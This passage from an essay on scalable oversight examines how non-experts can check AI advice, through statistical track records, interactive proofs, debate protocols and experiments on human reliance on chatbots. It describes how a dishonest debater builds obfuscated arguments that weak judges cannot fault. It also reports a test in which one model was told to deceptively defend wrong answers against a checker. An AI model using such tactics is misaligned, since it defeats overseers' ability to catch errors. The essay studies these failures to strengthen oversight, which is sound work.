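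Durán's *Beyond transparency* (2025) has since extended the theory from simulations to algorithms in general. Alvarado's *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism* (2024) examines the theory's use in justifying trust in machine learning.

The methods used to establish reliability must be reliable too. Durán and Formanek accept this difficulty and admit that they can't say where the chain of methods ends. For the homeowner's adviser, at least, it has to end in practice with an engineer inspecting real walls and comparing them with the system's answers.

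The philosopher Paul Humphreys raised a different objection. A forensic program might identify suspects correctly for years and then place an innocent person at the scene of a crime. One such error barely changes the success rate, yet Humphreys holds that it can be serious enough to make us stop calling the program reliable. Durán finds the challenge compelling. He replies that such errors occur when one of the grounds for thinking the program reliable is inadequate, incorrect or missing. He also sets out conditions for suspending or revising trust.

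The homeowner's calculation already accounts for part of the objection, because it counts the size of the loss separately from the chance of error. But an obvious mistake can also be evidence that the system doesn't work the way people thought. If it approves removing a wall when the photograph plainly shows a beam resting on that wall, she should lower her estimate of the system's reliability by far more than 1 in 500.

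### What a clean record proves

If an adviser's true error rate is *e*, the chance that it answers *n* independent questions without a mistake is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the error rate at which that chance falls to 5 per cent. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is close to 3/*n*. The homeowner would therefore need 500 answers without a mistake to bring the bound down to her threshold of 0.6 per cent.

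Her own experience can't establish anything close to that. If she has checked ten of the system's answers about building work and all ten were right, the error rate could still be as high as 26 per cent.

Even good advisers often make a mistake during testing. One that errs 0.5 per cent of the time is good enough for her purposes, but it has only an 8 per cent chance of getting through 500 cases without a mistake. With an error rate of 0.1 per cent, the chance is 61 per cent. After one mistake, the testers would need about 790 cases in total to establish the same bound on the error rate.

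Cheaper checks would not reduce the £300,000 total for a clean record, because more of them would be needed. Showing that the error rate is below the threshold *c*/*L* takes about 3*L*/*c* clean cases at *c* each, so the record costs about 3*L*, or three times the loss it is meant to guard against, whether a check costs £600 or £3,000. If an institution pays for the record and the true error rate is 0.1 per cent, each homeowner who skips the engineer's £600 check saves £500 on average, and the savings cover the cost of the record after 600 homeowners.

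All of this assumes that the cases are independent and representative. Fifty flats in one tower block may provide little more evidence than one flat, because they share a design and the system is likely to be right about all of them or wrong about all of them.

### Records that do not carry over

Representative cases are hard to get because a record can include only questions whose answers somebody has found out. A developer can easily test an AI system on textbook problems, but textbook problems include every load the student needs to know about, while the homeowner's question leaves out whatever the photographs don't show. Five hundred correct textbook answers would therefore put a bound on the error rate only for textbook problems, not for questions about altered Victorian houses.

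Durán describes an expensive case in which software's accurate record on one rocket didn't carry over to another. The guidance software of Ariane 5 reused modules that had worked properly on Ariane 4. Ariane 5 flew differently, and its horizontal velocity was too large a number for the space the software allotted. About 37 seconds after launch, the rocket veered off course and destroyed itself.

Testers could pick cases at random from the questions that people really ask, and pay for whatever check each one needs. This is feasible for questions about walls, but to check a prediction about the thirty-year effects of a pension reform, they would have to wait thirty years, and by then the AI system would be long out of use.

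Developers also cannot rely on users to report mistakes. If the system wrongly identifies a wall as load-bearing, the homeowner leaves it alone and nobody discovers the error. If it wrongly identifies the wall as safe to remove, the house may stand until the first severe storm, and she will be satisfied with the advice until then.

In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Manometer Readings*, Smith, an American building contractor, describes doubting a senior technician's claim that a new furnace would set its own airflow to suit an old air conditioner. The technician replied that if he was wrong there were "probably 200 air conditioners in Princeton with bad airflow", which he thought impossible. Smith came to believe there were many more than 200. The technician had decades of experience, but hardly any of his customers could have told him the airflow was wrong.

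### Buyers who can never judge the work

Economists call a service like this a *credence good*, whose quality the buyer can't judge even after buying it. Darby and Karni (1973) introduced the term, and Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) combined much of the theory in a single model. Car repairs and medical treatment are standard examples. The buyer may not know what she needed, so she can't tell whether the expert did too little or sold her too much.

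Much of Smith's evidence about heating and air conditioning is anecdotal, and he works in the trade he criticises. But he cites a study of 13,000 air conditioners in California, in which 57 per cent had the wrong amount of refrigerant and 21 per cent had inadequate airflow. Work this poor can evidently persist in a market for years when buyers can't see it.

One protection is to make the seller liable for bad work, but this works only if somebody eventually discovers the fault and shows who caused it. For AI advice, that would require a record of the exact question and answer, and a rule about who pays when the homeowner left out something that mattered. Liability would also work better against false acceptance than against false rejection, because a collapsed ceiling leads to an investigation, whereas nobody looks into an unnecessary steel beam that holds up. Paying for faults also doesn't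 guarantee that anyone diagnoses them properly. Smith reports that, according to manufacturers, most major parts that contractors return under warranty still work, but the manufacturers usually refund them anyway.

A certifier checks a product before it is sold, and many buyers share the cost. Certification fails if the certifier accepts paperwork in place of measurements. Building codes in the United States, for example, require a calculation of each house's heating and cooling needs. One of the largest firms in New Jersey installed whatever equipment the salesperson thought suitable, then took an old sizing calculation from its files and put the new address on it. It submitted the same handful of designs for thousands of homes, and was discovered only when a temporary employee forgot to rename the files. A certifier of AI advice would have to pay engineers to inspect a random sample of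 real cases, keep those cases from the developer, and repeat the inspection whenever the developer changed the model. The certificate should also state which kinds of house it covers.

A third protection is to separate diagnosis from repair, so that whoever diagnoses the problem earns nothing from fixing it. Smith describes technicians who receive a commission on whatever they sell during a service call, and some who falsely declare a heating system beyond repair to sell a new one. An AI system could offer cheap diagnoses without this conflict of interest, as long as its operator takes no commission from the builders it recommends. But separation only removes a motive for bad advice; it does not supply missing information. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many building managers and technicians said that their ventilation systems could not cope with better air filters. Smith thinks this was very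 rarely true and blames obstinacy and ignorance, since most of them had no means of measuring the pressure. An honest AI system that has only a few photographs of a wall also lacks the means to measure what is wrong.

Smith would rather give buyers something they can measure themselves. A driver who can't diagnose an engine can still notice whether the car uses less fuel after a repair, and a carbon dioxide monitor in a classroom gives parents similar feedback about the ventilation. Someone taking advice from an AI system can ask beforehand what she would notice if the advice were wrong, and how soon. Bad advice about heating settings may show up as a higher bill next month, while bad advice about removing a wall may show up as a crack in the ceiling after the builder has started work.

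## Can a non-expert check a long argument in small pieces?

AI advice often comes with an argument that is too long or technical for the overseer to judge as a whole, although she could follow many of its steps one at a time. She might pick a few steps, ask the AI to support them, and use its answers to decide whether to believe the rest. How reliable this is depends mostly on how many of the steps would show a mistake if the conclusion were wrong.

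Computer scientists have studied this kind of questioning since the 1980s. In an *interactive proof*, a powerful *prover* makes a claim, and a much weaker *verifier*, who doesn't trust the prover, asks questions until she can decide whether to accept it. Suppose a man tells his colour-blind friend that two otherwise identical balls have different colours. She shows him one in each hand, puts them behind her back and tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them. Then she shows him the balls again and asks whether she swapped them. He can always tell if the colours differ, but if they are the same he has to guess, and his chance of guessing right ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024. If he gets all ten right, she can be almost certain that the colours differ, even though she can't see the difference herself.

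Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, recall two classic results about what a weak verifier can check. In 1992 Shamir proved that a fast verifier can check any computation that needs only a moderate amount of memory, even one that would take her far too long to run. The other result, the PCP theorem, covers any mathematical problem whose solutions a computer can check reasonably fast. A prover can rewrite such a solution so that a verifier can test it meaningfully by reading just three randomly chosen bits. The rewriting spreads any error across the whole text, so those three bits give the verifier a fair chance of detecting it.

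Both results apply only to claims with an exact mathematical definition. They fail if some steps depend on a source that the verifier can consult but not describe mathematically, such as a person's judgement of whether a contract clause is fair.

### A verifier who makes mistakes

The classical theory also assumes that the verifier carries out every check correctly. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, replace this ideal verifier with a person who sometimes makes mistakes. In their example, an organiser's AI system has drawn up a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. Suppose the schedule has Lee giving a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and sitting on a panel from 10:15 to 10:45. If the organiser asks whether Lee can attend both, the AI system must point to the two entries, and she can find the conflict by comparing them. One failed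 check is enough to reject the schedule, but it is harder to say how many checks must pass before she should accept it.

Before she questions the AI system, the organiser lists everything the schedule must satisfy. Each of the ten sessions must have its speakers and room available, which gives ten requirements. Each of the 45 pairs of sessions adds two more, that they don't need the same room at the same time and that they don't need the same speaker at the same time, which brings the total to 100. In each round she draws one requirement at random, asks the AI system for the relevant records and compares them with the originals. Because she wrote the list first, the system's answers can't change what she checks.

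The calculation uses four numbers:

- *q* is the highest probability that a false claim passes a check carried out correctly. If one requirement in 100 is broken, *q* is 0.99.
- *c* is the lowest probability that the organiser carries out a check correctly, whatever answer she has just received.
- *a* is the lowest probability that an honest AI system answers adequately when its claim is true, for example by citing the right records.
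- *δ* is the highest risk of false acceptance that she will tolerate.

A false claim is sure to fail only if the check would expose the error and she carries it out correctly. In the worst case, then, it passes with probability

*r* = 1 − *c*(1 − *q*)

She keeps a running evidence value, which starts at 1. Each passed check divides it by *r*, so it grows. A failed check sets it to zero, and she rejects the schedule. She accepts the schedule once the value reaches 1/*δ*, which is 20 if she tolerates a 5 per cent risk. If she runs out of time first, she rejects it.

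Suppose the schedule has a conflict. In each round, the evidence value is divided by *r* with probability at most *r* and otherwise falls to zero, so on average it never grows. A quantity that starts at 1, never goes below zero and never grows on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. More generally, by Theorem 1, the probability of ever accepting a false claim is at most *δ*, however the AI system adapts its answers.

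Theorem 2 gives a lower bound on the chance that the organiser accepts a true claim. If *K* passed checks reach the threshold and she has time for them, that chance is at least (*ac*)*ᴷ* when *a* and *c* are the same in every round. Each further check makes false acceptance less likely but gives a true claim another chance to fail. Neither theorem requires the rounds to be independent, so one mistake may make another more likely, as long as her chance of getting a check right never falls below *c*.

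### How many checks are enough

Suppose the organiser tolerates a 5 per cent risk of false acceptance and the AI system always answers adequately, so *a* is 1. These are the results for different assumptions about the error and about her own accuracy:

| Share of possible checks that reveal the error | Checks carried out correctly | Passes needed | Guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim |
|---|---|---|---|
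| 1 in 2 | 99% | 5 | 95% |
| 1 in 2 | 90% | 6 | 53% |
| 1 in 100 | 99% | 302 | 5% |

When half of all possible checks would reveal the error and she gets 99 per cent of checks right, *r* is 0.505 and each pass nearly doubles the evidence. The evidence reaches 15.4 after four passes and 30.4 after five, so five suffice. When only one check in 100 would reveal the error, each pass adds 1 per cent to the evidence. She then needs 302 passes, and she has less than a 5 per cent chance of getting all 302 checks right.

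Her own accuracy matters a great deal even when the error is easy to find. If she gets only 90 per cent of checks right, five passes leave a 5.03 per cent risk of false acceptance, so she needs a sixth. Her chance of carrying out all six correctly is only 53 per cent. That is her minimum chance of accepting a true claim, because it assumes that every slip makes her reject it. An organiser who misreads a time may still reach the right verdict.

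If one broken requirement in 100 would spoil the schedule, she should check all 100. Under the same worst-case assumptions, with 99 per cent accuracy, she would miss the broken requirement at most 1 per cent of the time, but she might accept a sound schedule only 37 per cent of the time. She can improve on this by looking again at each apparent conflict and rejecting the schedule only if she finds the conflict again. If errors in the two looks are independent, she accepts a sound schedule at least 99 per cent of the time and a bad one at most 2 per cent of the time. Second looks would also make random checking workable, but she would still need about 300 random checks.

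To reduce the risk of missing an error to 5 per cent, the number of random checks that must pass is about three divided by the share of checks that would reveal the error. For a single error, that is about three times the length of the list. Not checking the same requirement twice helps, but not enough to make sampling worthwhile, because she must still check 95 of the 100 requirements to have a 95 per cent chance of including the broken one.

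Zhang and colleagues also give an example in which at least half of the possible checks reveal an error if there is one. An AI system multiplies two large tables of numbers, called matrices, and a person wants to know whether the resulting table is right. She adds together a random set of its columns and compares the sum with the correct one, which she can calculate from the two original tables with much less work than redoing the multiplication. If a column contains an error, including it changes the sum by the wrong amount. Errors in other columns might cancel this out, but for any choice of those columns, the sum can't be right both with the faulty column and without it. At least half of the possible selections therefore reveal the error.

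They compare five such checks with direct multiplication, allowing the same total effort for both methods. In their calculation, a person who multiplies directly has up to a 6.2 per cent risk of accepting a wrong product because they may slip, and the five small checks reduce this risk to 3.3 per cent. But the figures for mental effort are illustrative. If direct multiplication took half the effort they assume, its risk would be 3.4 per cent, and it would accept correct products more reliably than the small checks.

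An organiser would probably rather follow up suspicious entries than pick requirements at random. She may do both, but only the random picks have a known chance of finding an error. If she gets 90 per cent of checks right, she needs 332 passes when she picks at random in every round, and 1,663 when she does so in only one round out of five.

Nobody has yet tested whether people can meet the theorems' conditions. If participants in an experiment got 99 per cent of checks right on average, that would not establish *c* = 0.99, because *c* must hold in every round, even one where the AI system presents accurate records so confusingly that the organiser misreads them.

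### Which advice spreads its errors

Small random checks work when a wrong conclusion requires many wrong steps. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) call a computation *robust* if changing a small fraction of the answers it relies on can't change its result.

Suppose a café owner asks an AI system to read 2,000 customer reviews, and it reports that most are favourable, with 1,200 for and 800 against. If this conclusion is false, the system must have mislabelled at least 200 reviews, or one in ten. The owner could draw 29 reviews at random, judge them correctly herself, and accept the conclusion only if the system labelled them all correctly. If the conclusion is false, she has less than a 5 per cent chance of accepting it. However, a system that mislabels 2 per cent of reviews, too few to change the conclusion, has a 44 per cent chance of failing this test. The owner could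 allow for a few wrong labels by drawing a larger sample.

The same approach works for other claims about totals and proportions, such as an estimate of how many invoices are overdue. It can also expose an AI system that invents a large share of its references. But it can't show that every reference is real, because one invented reference in a list of 100 is as hard to find as one conflict in the schedule.

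Much of the advice that people most want to check is not robust. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras point out that misplaced commas in laws and contracts have cost companies and governments millions of dollars. A single interaction between two drugs can make a treatment plan dangerous even if the rest of the plan is right. One overlooked load is enough to make the homeowner's advice about the wall wrong.

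She would also need an engineer to list the functions a wall might serve, whereas the conference organiser, like anyone else, can list what a schedule must satisfy. In the CROSSUK case, a layperson could have checked randomly chosen lines of the calculations, found them all correct, and still not have known that the design ignored wind.

Chen and colleagues suggest making many tasks robust through redundancy, for example by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. This works well when the conclusion rests on a large vote, but less well for a long chain of reasoning in which every step matters. If five people judge each of 100 steps, three wrong answers out of 500 can reverse the result if they fall on the same step.

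### Arguments in which no single step looks wrong

If an error is rare, it would help to have someone point it out. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes using this idea to train AI systems on tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a person decides which has given the most true and useful information. If one system defends a 200-page contract and the other objects to a clause on page 140, the person may need to read only that clause.

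Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano tested debate with people playing the AI systems. They reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater can often build an *obfuscated argument*, which contains a fatal error that neither side can locate. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong, but can only say that each step is probably fine.

They illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a code-breaking challenge. A quick test shows that the number is a product of smaller primes without revealing what they are. A dishonest debater claims that it has no such factors, and argues that there are none below some number *X* and none above *X*. At least one of these statements is false, but an honest opponent would have to be able to break the code to reliably say which. The dishonest debater can keep dividing the ranges into smaller ones, and almost every statement about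 a small range will be true, so a judge who checks a few will probably find nothing wrong.

Barnes and Christiano thought this example was too simple to defeat a real debate, because the honest side might convince the judge that factoring is much harder than testing for primes. They worried more about debates on physics questions, such as how a floating iceberg behaves, where honest and dishonest arguments looked alike. One honest argument had around 30 steps with less than half of it worked out. A judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident to favour the honest side on a single step, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

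A dishonest debater can build such an argument without knowing where the mistake is. In the method Barnes and Christiano describe, the debater picks a plausible sub-claim that would support the answer and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, argues for it, and repeats. Eventually the debater either is defending something true or has accumulated enough false assumptions to defend almost anything.

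They concluded that we can trust a large argument only if random checks could find its flaws, either because the argument is small enough or because it would take many flaws to make it wrong. The conference schedule example leads to the same conclusion. They also believed that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument. For example, an experienced engineer may be right to be 90 per cent confident about a wall after seeing similar ones for years, yet be unable to turn that experience into steps a layperson could verify.

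### Theoretical replies

The later protocols make it possible to prove that a weak verifier will catch errors, but each depends on an assumption that may not hold.

In *doubly-efficient debate*, the protocol Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2023, the AI system defending an answer must write out its full reasoning in steps that people could judge. An opposing AI system checks every step, and a person judges only the disputed one. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the reasoning is, and the honest system doesn't need much more computation than solving the problem takes. Obfuscation no longer works because the opponent can examine the whole argument in a form that people can judge. But one of the two systems must argue honestly, and both must be able to predict what people would say about each step. The full argument may also be too long to write, because, as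 *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains, an argument that is short in a form an AI system could judge can be infeasibly long in a form people could judge.

Prover-estimator debate (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*) aims to avoid writing out the whole argument. One AI system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones, and another, the estimator, assigns each a probability. The prover picks a probability that it thinks is wrong and says whether it should be higher or lower, and the two systems then debate that smaller claim. If the prover has hidden an error so well that it can't find the error itself, the estimator can give low probabilities to many of the smaller claims. The prover then can't reliably say which of them is too low, so uncertainty about where the flaw lies counts against the prover.

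In exchange, the protocol rejects some correct arguments. The prover can win with a true claim only if its argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't greatly change the conclusion. Long chains of reasoning often fail this condition. If a conclusion requires 20 independent steps to be true and each has a probability of 0.99, the conclusion has a probability of 0.82. Lowering each step's probability to 0.96 reduces that to 0.44. An honest estimator can defeat a false claim even without stability, so the protocol errs towards rejecting true claims. The definition of stability in the paper's first version caused an error in the main theorem, which three researchers who are now co-authors found and corrected.

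Chen and colleagues drop the second AI system. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan have proved that this can't work for every computation that relies on an outside source. If the result depends on every answer from the source being right, the verifier has to check them all. Chen and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the computation is robust, so the verifier can spot-check the answers. They also have a separate protocol for sources with a simple algebraic structure, in which the verifier needs only one query. A standard conversion can give a database this structure, but human judgement is unlikely to have it.

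Guan and colleagues also assume robustness, and reduce the work by *rewinding* the AI system. The verifier saves a copy of the system's state, asks a question, restores the copy and asks another. Since the system doesn't remember the earlier question, it can't adjust its next answer to fit. The guarantee fails if the system can store information somewhere the verifier doesn't rewind. In an experiment, a small program that recognises handwritten digits stood in for the human judge. The verifier typically consulted it about 76 times, while running the largest computation directly would have needed 67 million consultations. But verification was faster than running the computation directly only when the computation needed more than about seven million consultations.

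According to *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026), researchers have so far got round the impossibility result by assuming either an honest opponent or a robust computation. The homeowner can't be sure of either. She also couldn't carry out these protocols by hand, although opening a new chat before each question is a crude form of rewinding if the service doesn't carry information between chats.

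The theory also treats human judgements as correct by definition. That is reasonable when judging whether a story is funny, and perhaps whether a contract says what a client wants, but the homeowner can be wrong about a load path. Zhang and colleagues allow for human mistakes, but their approach requires checks with a known chance of exposing an error, which the homeowner doesn't have either.

### Early experiments with people and AI models

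William Saunders and colleagues at the research organisation Ought (2020) tested whether people could judge an argument when each of them saw only one step, a method they called *factored evaluation*. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert, wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false, and supported the claim with smaller claims and quotations. A second expert added quotations against it. Participants who hadn't read the review then judged the steps, and the researchers accepted the claim only if the combined judgements of every step were favourable.

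Without any supporting argument, participants did no better than chance. With the fullest arguments, factored evaluation accepted 10 of 24 true claims and 1 of 25 false ones, but the researchers chose the scoring rule for this result after seeing the data. Under another plausible rule, only about 60 per cent of the accepted claims were true. Participants disagreed widely about individual steps and tended to believe both true and false claims.

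When participants accepted a false claim, it was usually because they didn't notice that evidence was missing. One argument was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement was spreading despite a ban in China. The supporting claims seemed to fit, but the reviewer was actually pleased by the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert couldn't explain this because the rules allowed only quotations. People might have done better with better rules, and 49 arguments about film reviews are too few to settle how well the method works. But they do show that breaking an argument into small steps doesn't necessarily make each step easy to judge.

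Zhang and colleagues ran simulations in which one AI model defended its answers to difficult exam questions and another challenged them. The questions were the 198 science questions in GPQA Diamond and 513 multiple-choice items from Humanity's Last Exam. The table shows how often the challenger accepted the first model's initial answer unchanged.

| Questions | Defender and challenger | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
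|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini | 2 of 45 (4%) | 83 of 153 (54%) |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash-Lite | 3 of 8 (38%) | 109 of 190 (57%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 110 of 298 (37%) | 158 of 215 (73%) |

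Haiku's acceptance was a useful sign that an answer was right on GPQA Diamond, but not on the harder exam, where it accepted a slightly larger share of wrong answers than of right ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the challenger may lack the knowledge to check difficult claims and may question only those it partly understands. A layperson could easily leave the claims they don't understand unquestioned too.

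In two further tests on GPQA Diamond, the researchers told Sonnet to deliberately defend a wrong answer. Haiku accepted 6 per cent of these defences, and 9 per cent when Sonnet was also told that its challenger was a smaller model. These rates are encouraging, but the tests cover only two ways of deceiving one challenger. The simulations also don't test the theorems, because the challenger drew no random checks, kept no evidence value and could accept an answer without asking anything. No people took part, so the results are weak evidence of how a tired or inexpert person would do. Even for debate, evidence about human judges has to come from separate experiments.

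### When a computer checks every step

In mathematics, a non-expert can have every step of an argument checked, rather than a sample, if a mathematician or an AI system writes the proof in the language of a *proof assistant* such as Lean. This is a program that confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules. It will catch an invalid step even if the proof is obscure and a million steps long, and the person running it doesn't need to understand any of the steps.

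AI systems now produce enough mathematics to make this kind of checking valuable. On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, many with formal proofs in Lean. The Next Web's article *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* reported OpenAI's warning that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. A computer can check the formal proofs without specialists, who would need a great deal of time to read all 722 manuscripts closely.

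A person must still check that the formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript. Lean would accept a proof that every even prime number greater than 2 is divisible by 1,000, because there are no such numbers and so no exceptions. A mistaken definition in advanced mathematics can make a theorem empty in the same way, and the mistake is harder to notice. It can also make the theorem much weaker than its title suggests. Lean can list the axioms, or unproved assumptions, behind a proof, but it can't check whether a definition captures what mathematicians mean by a term.

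Comparing the formal statement with the intended claim is usually far less work than checking the proof, but it may take just as much specialist knowledge. The OpenAI release includes a claimed proof of the Hodge conjecture for objects called CM abelian varieties. A layperson could run Lean on a formal proof of such a result and see that it passes, but she would need a mathematician to tell her whether the definitions describe those objects. Of these two checks, only running Lean is bounded in Osano's sense.

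Research on oversight can also benefit from Lean. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras used it to write one of their main theorems about debate. Attempting a full Lean proof would probably have exposed the error in the first version of prover-estimator debate, since Lean rejects proofs with gaps. However, such a proof could not have shown that real arguments are stable.

Advice about the physical world has the same limitation. An AI system could give the homeowner a formal proof that a steel beam of a certain size will hold up her floor, given the weight of the floor, the strength of the steel and the condition of the brickwork at each end. If the computer verifies the proof, she can trust the reasoning. But one premise is that the brickwork is sound, and if the mortar has crumbled, the beam may fall even though every step was valid. Somebody has to inspect the wall, and for some premises the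 only decisive check is a hazardous test.

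## Do non-experts catch wrong advice on their own?

People who take advice from a chatbot usually ask more questions, perhaps search the web, and then decide. Few run a proof assistant or check items picked at random from a list. The first result from experiments on how well this informal checking works was encouraging.

In 2022 Bowman and colleagues hired ten people to answer difficult multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot, a 52-billion-parameter language model that often made mistakes. Five of them worked on exam questions, many of which needed specialised knowledge. The other five answered questions about short stories of around 5,000 words, with five minutes for each question, too little time to read the story. Participants could question the chatbot however they liked and restart the conversation at any time.

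| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model alone, best method tried | 66% | 67% |
| People using the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People using an unreliable model therefore did better than the model alone and better than they did without it, but the results come from only eight people. The researchers left out one person in each group who had scored far higher than the others without help, because the sandwiching design needs participants who know less than the model. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which an overseer with a real problem wouldn't, although their scores hardly improved between the first half of the work and the second. They also became overconfident. When the combined vote of the four participants on an exam question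 had a confidence of 99 per cent, it was right 81 per cent of the time.

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reexamine the transcripts and doubt that participants caught many of the model's errors on the exam questions. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that led to a right answer and 5.6 in those that led to a wrong one. Accuracy was highest when participants sent no messages. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest.

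A rough calculation shows how much this strategy could achieve. Suppose participants knew some answers for certain and guessed among the four options on the rest. To score 57 per cent alone, they must have known about 43 per cent of the answers. If they then accepted the model's answer to every other question, and it was right 57 per cent of the time there too, they would have scored 76 per cent. They actually scored 75. The assumptions are crude, and the model probably did worse on questions that people also found hard, but people could have reached that score without catching any errors on questions they couldn't already answer.

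The transcripts don't prove that questioning the model was useless, since people probably talk longer about hard questions and get more of them wrong anyway. But if the explanation is correct, the benefit depends on people knowing things that the model doesn't. When they know nothing about a question, the same strategy makes them exactly as accurate as the model. The homeowner is roughly in this position when she asks about her wall.

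On the story questions, Recchia and colleagues found no relationship between the length of a conversation and its accuracy. Participants could ask the model for a quotation and then look for it in the story, which one of them called the most reliable strategy. This check works because confirming that a quotation is real takes no special knowledge, although the reader must still judge whether it answers the question.

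### Questions that participants could not answer

Recchia and colleagues then chose subjects they expected participants to know little about: contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language whose grammar follows formal logic. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a longer version of the same paper, describes a first experiment in which 192 people each answered four questions with two options. They answered alone, then chatted with gpt-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from March 2023, and answered again. Half also read model-written arguments for both options before the chat. Overall accuracy rose from 55 to 71 per cent, but the model alone scored 75 per cent.

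Each of the 192 participants answered four questions, one of which the model had answered wrongly when the researchers asked it directly. Participants got that question right in 72 of the 192 cases. In 20 of the 72, the model simply supported the right answer when the participant asked. In 40, the participant got the model to make contradictory statements, or worked out the answer by combining its replies to different questions. The overall score implies that participants also ended up with a wrong answer in about 100 of the 576 cases where the model had been right, so they lost more right answers than they gained.

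Accuracy isn't always the right measure, though. Suppose the homeowner's adviser is right 95 per cent of the time, and she rejects 37.5 per cent of its wrong answers and 18 per cent of its right ones, much as these participants did. She would make the right decision about 80 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent if she believed everything. Yet with the figures assumed earlier, she would be £165 better off on average than if she believed everything, before counting her time, because removing a load-bearing wall costs her ten times what the kitchen is worth.

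The main experiment gave people a much better chance of catching wrong advice. Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers in the UK and gave each of them 48 questions over several weeks. The medical questions were about surgery. For each question, participants first estimated how likely each option was to be correct. They then read an answer from the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which the researchers described as usually but not always correct, and revised their estimates. Finally, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and gave a final estimate. About half also received six research suggestions, which GPT-4 had written to help people evaluate that particular answer.

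GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions, so anyone who accepted all its answers would have scored 75 per cent. People without the suggestions scored 74 per cent, and people with them scored 73 per cent. Participants each spent around 16 hours on research, but on average they did no better than if they had accepted every answer without checking. The scores were also close together, with a standard deviation of about two questions in the group without suggestions, as we would expect if most people mostly accepted GPT-4's answers.

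The difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance. The experiment had enough participants to detect a benefit of about eight percentage points, so it could have missed a smaller one. But there was no sign of one. Among the 67 people who took part first, those with suggestions did slightly worse than those without, and among the 39 who followed there was no clear difference.

Specialists later examined the suggestions for the 12 questions that GPT-4 had got wrong. For every question, they found at least one suggestion that could have led a non-expert towards the right answer. On average, though, they judged that only 39 per cent of the suggestions could have done so, and only 55 per cent of those GPT-4 had marked as high priority. A layperson had no way to tell which suggestions were worth following, and many of the suggestions would have taken far longer than 20 minutes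 to follow. The suggestions also made people slightly less willing to accept GPT-4's right answers, but no less willing to accept its wrong ones.

### Why finding nothing looked like confirmation

Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after researching it, even when it was wrong, although their confidence rose less in those cases. Their written explanations suggest why. One participant who had followed all the suggestions found "no information which specifically disputed" the answer and concluded that the AI must be correct. Another could not understand the legal material well enough to decide and sided with the AI, reasoning that it is usually right.

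Finding no objection to an answer is good evidence for it only if the search would probably have exposed a wrong answer. Suppose an answer has a 75 per cent chance of being right, and that searching never turns up anything against a right answer. If the search would expose a wrong answer four times out of five, finding nothing raises the chance that the answer is right to 94 per cent. If it would do so only one time in five, the chance rises to just 79 per cent. An engineer's search of the building regulations might be the first kind, while a layperson's is more likely to be the second.

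It is therefore reasonable to become somewhat more confident in an answer after a search finds no error. But when the answer is wrong, the search will sometimes reveal this and the searcher will lose all confidence in it. Across all wrong answers, these losses should outweigh the small gains from searches that find no error. In the example where the search exposes one error in five, average confidence in wrong answers should fall from 75 to 63 per cent. In the experiment it rose, so participants either gave too much weight to finding no error or found sources that misled them.

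Recchia and colleagues attribute the result to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to seek and favour information that fits one's existing beliefs. In this case, the belief came from GPT-4. They also discuss *automation bias*, the tendency to assume a machine's answer is correct and pay too little attention to evidence against it. The two can reinforce each other, since a person who assumes the machine is right will then notice whatever agrees with it.

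However, everyone in the experiment saw GPT-4's answer before doing the research, so the experiment can't show how many errors they missed because the answer biased them, and how many because it's hard to learn enough about surgery in 20 minutes. One of Bowman's participants thought that asking the model for separate facts before its answer helped them avoid believing false answers. This may be good practice, but forming an opinion first doesn't seem to be enough. Recchia's participants had to give their own estimate before they saw the model's answer, and they still ended up no more accurate than the model.

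### Patients and chatbots

In the medical experiment by Bean and colleagues, which ran from August to October 2024, the AI systems contained much more medical knowledge than participants got from them. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Participants chose a level of care for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people was a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's.

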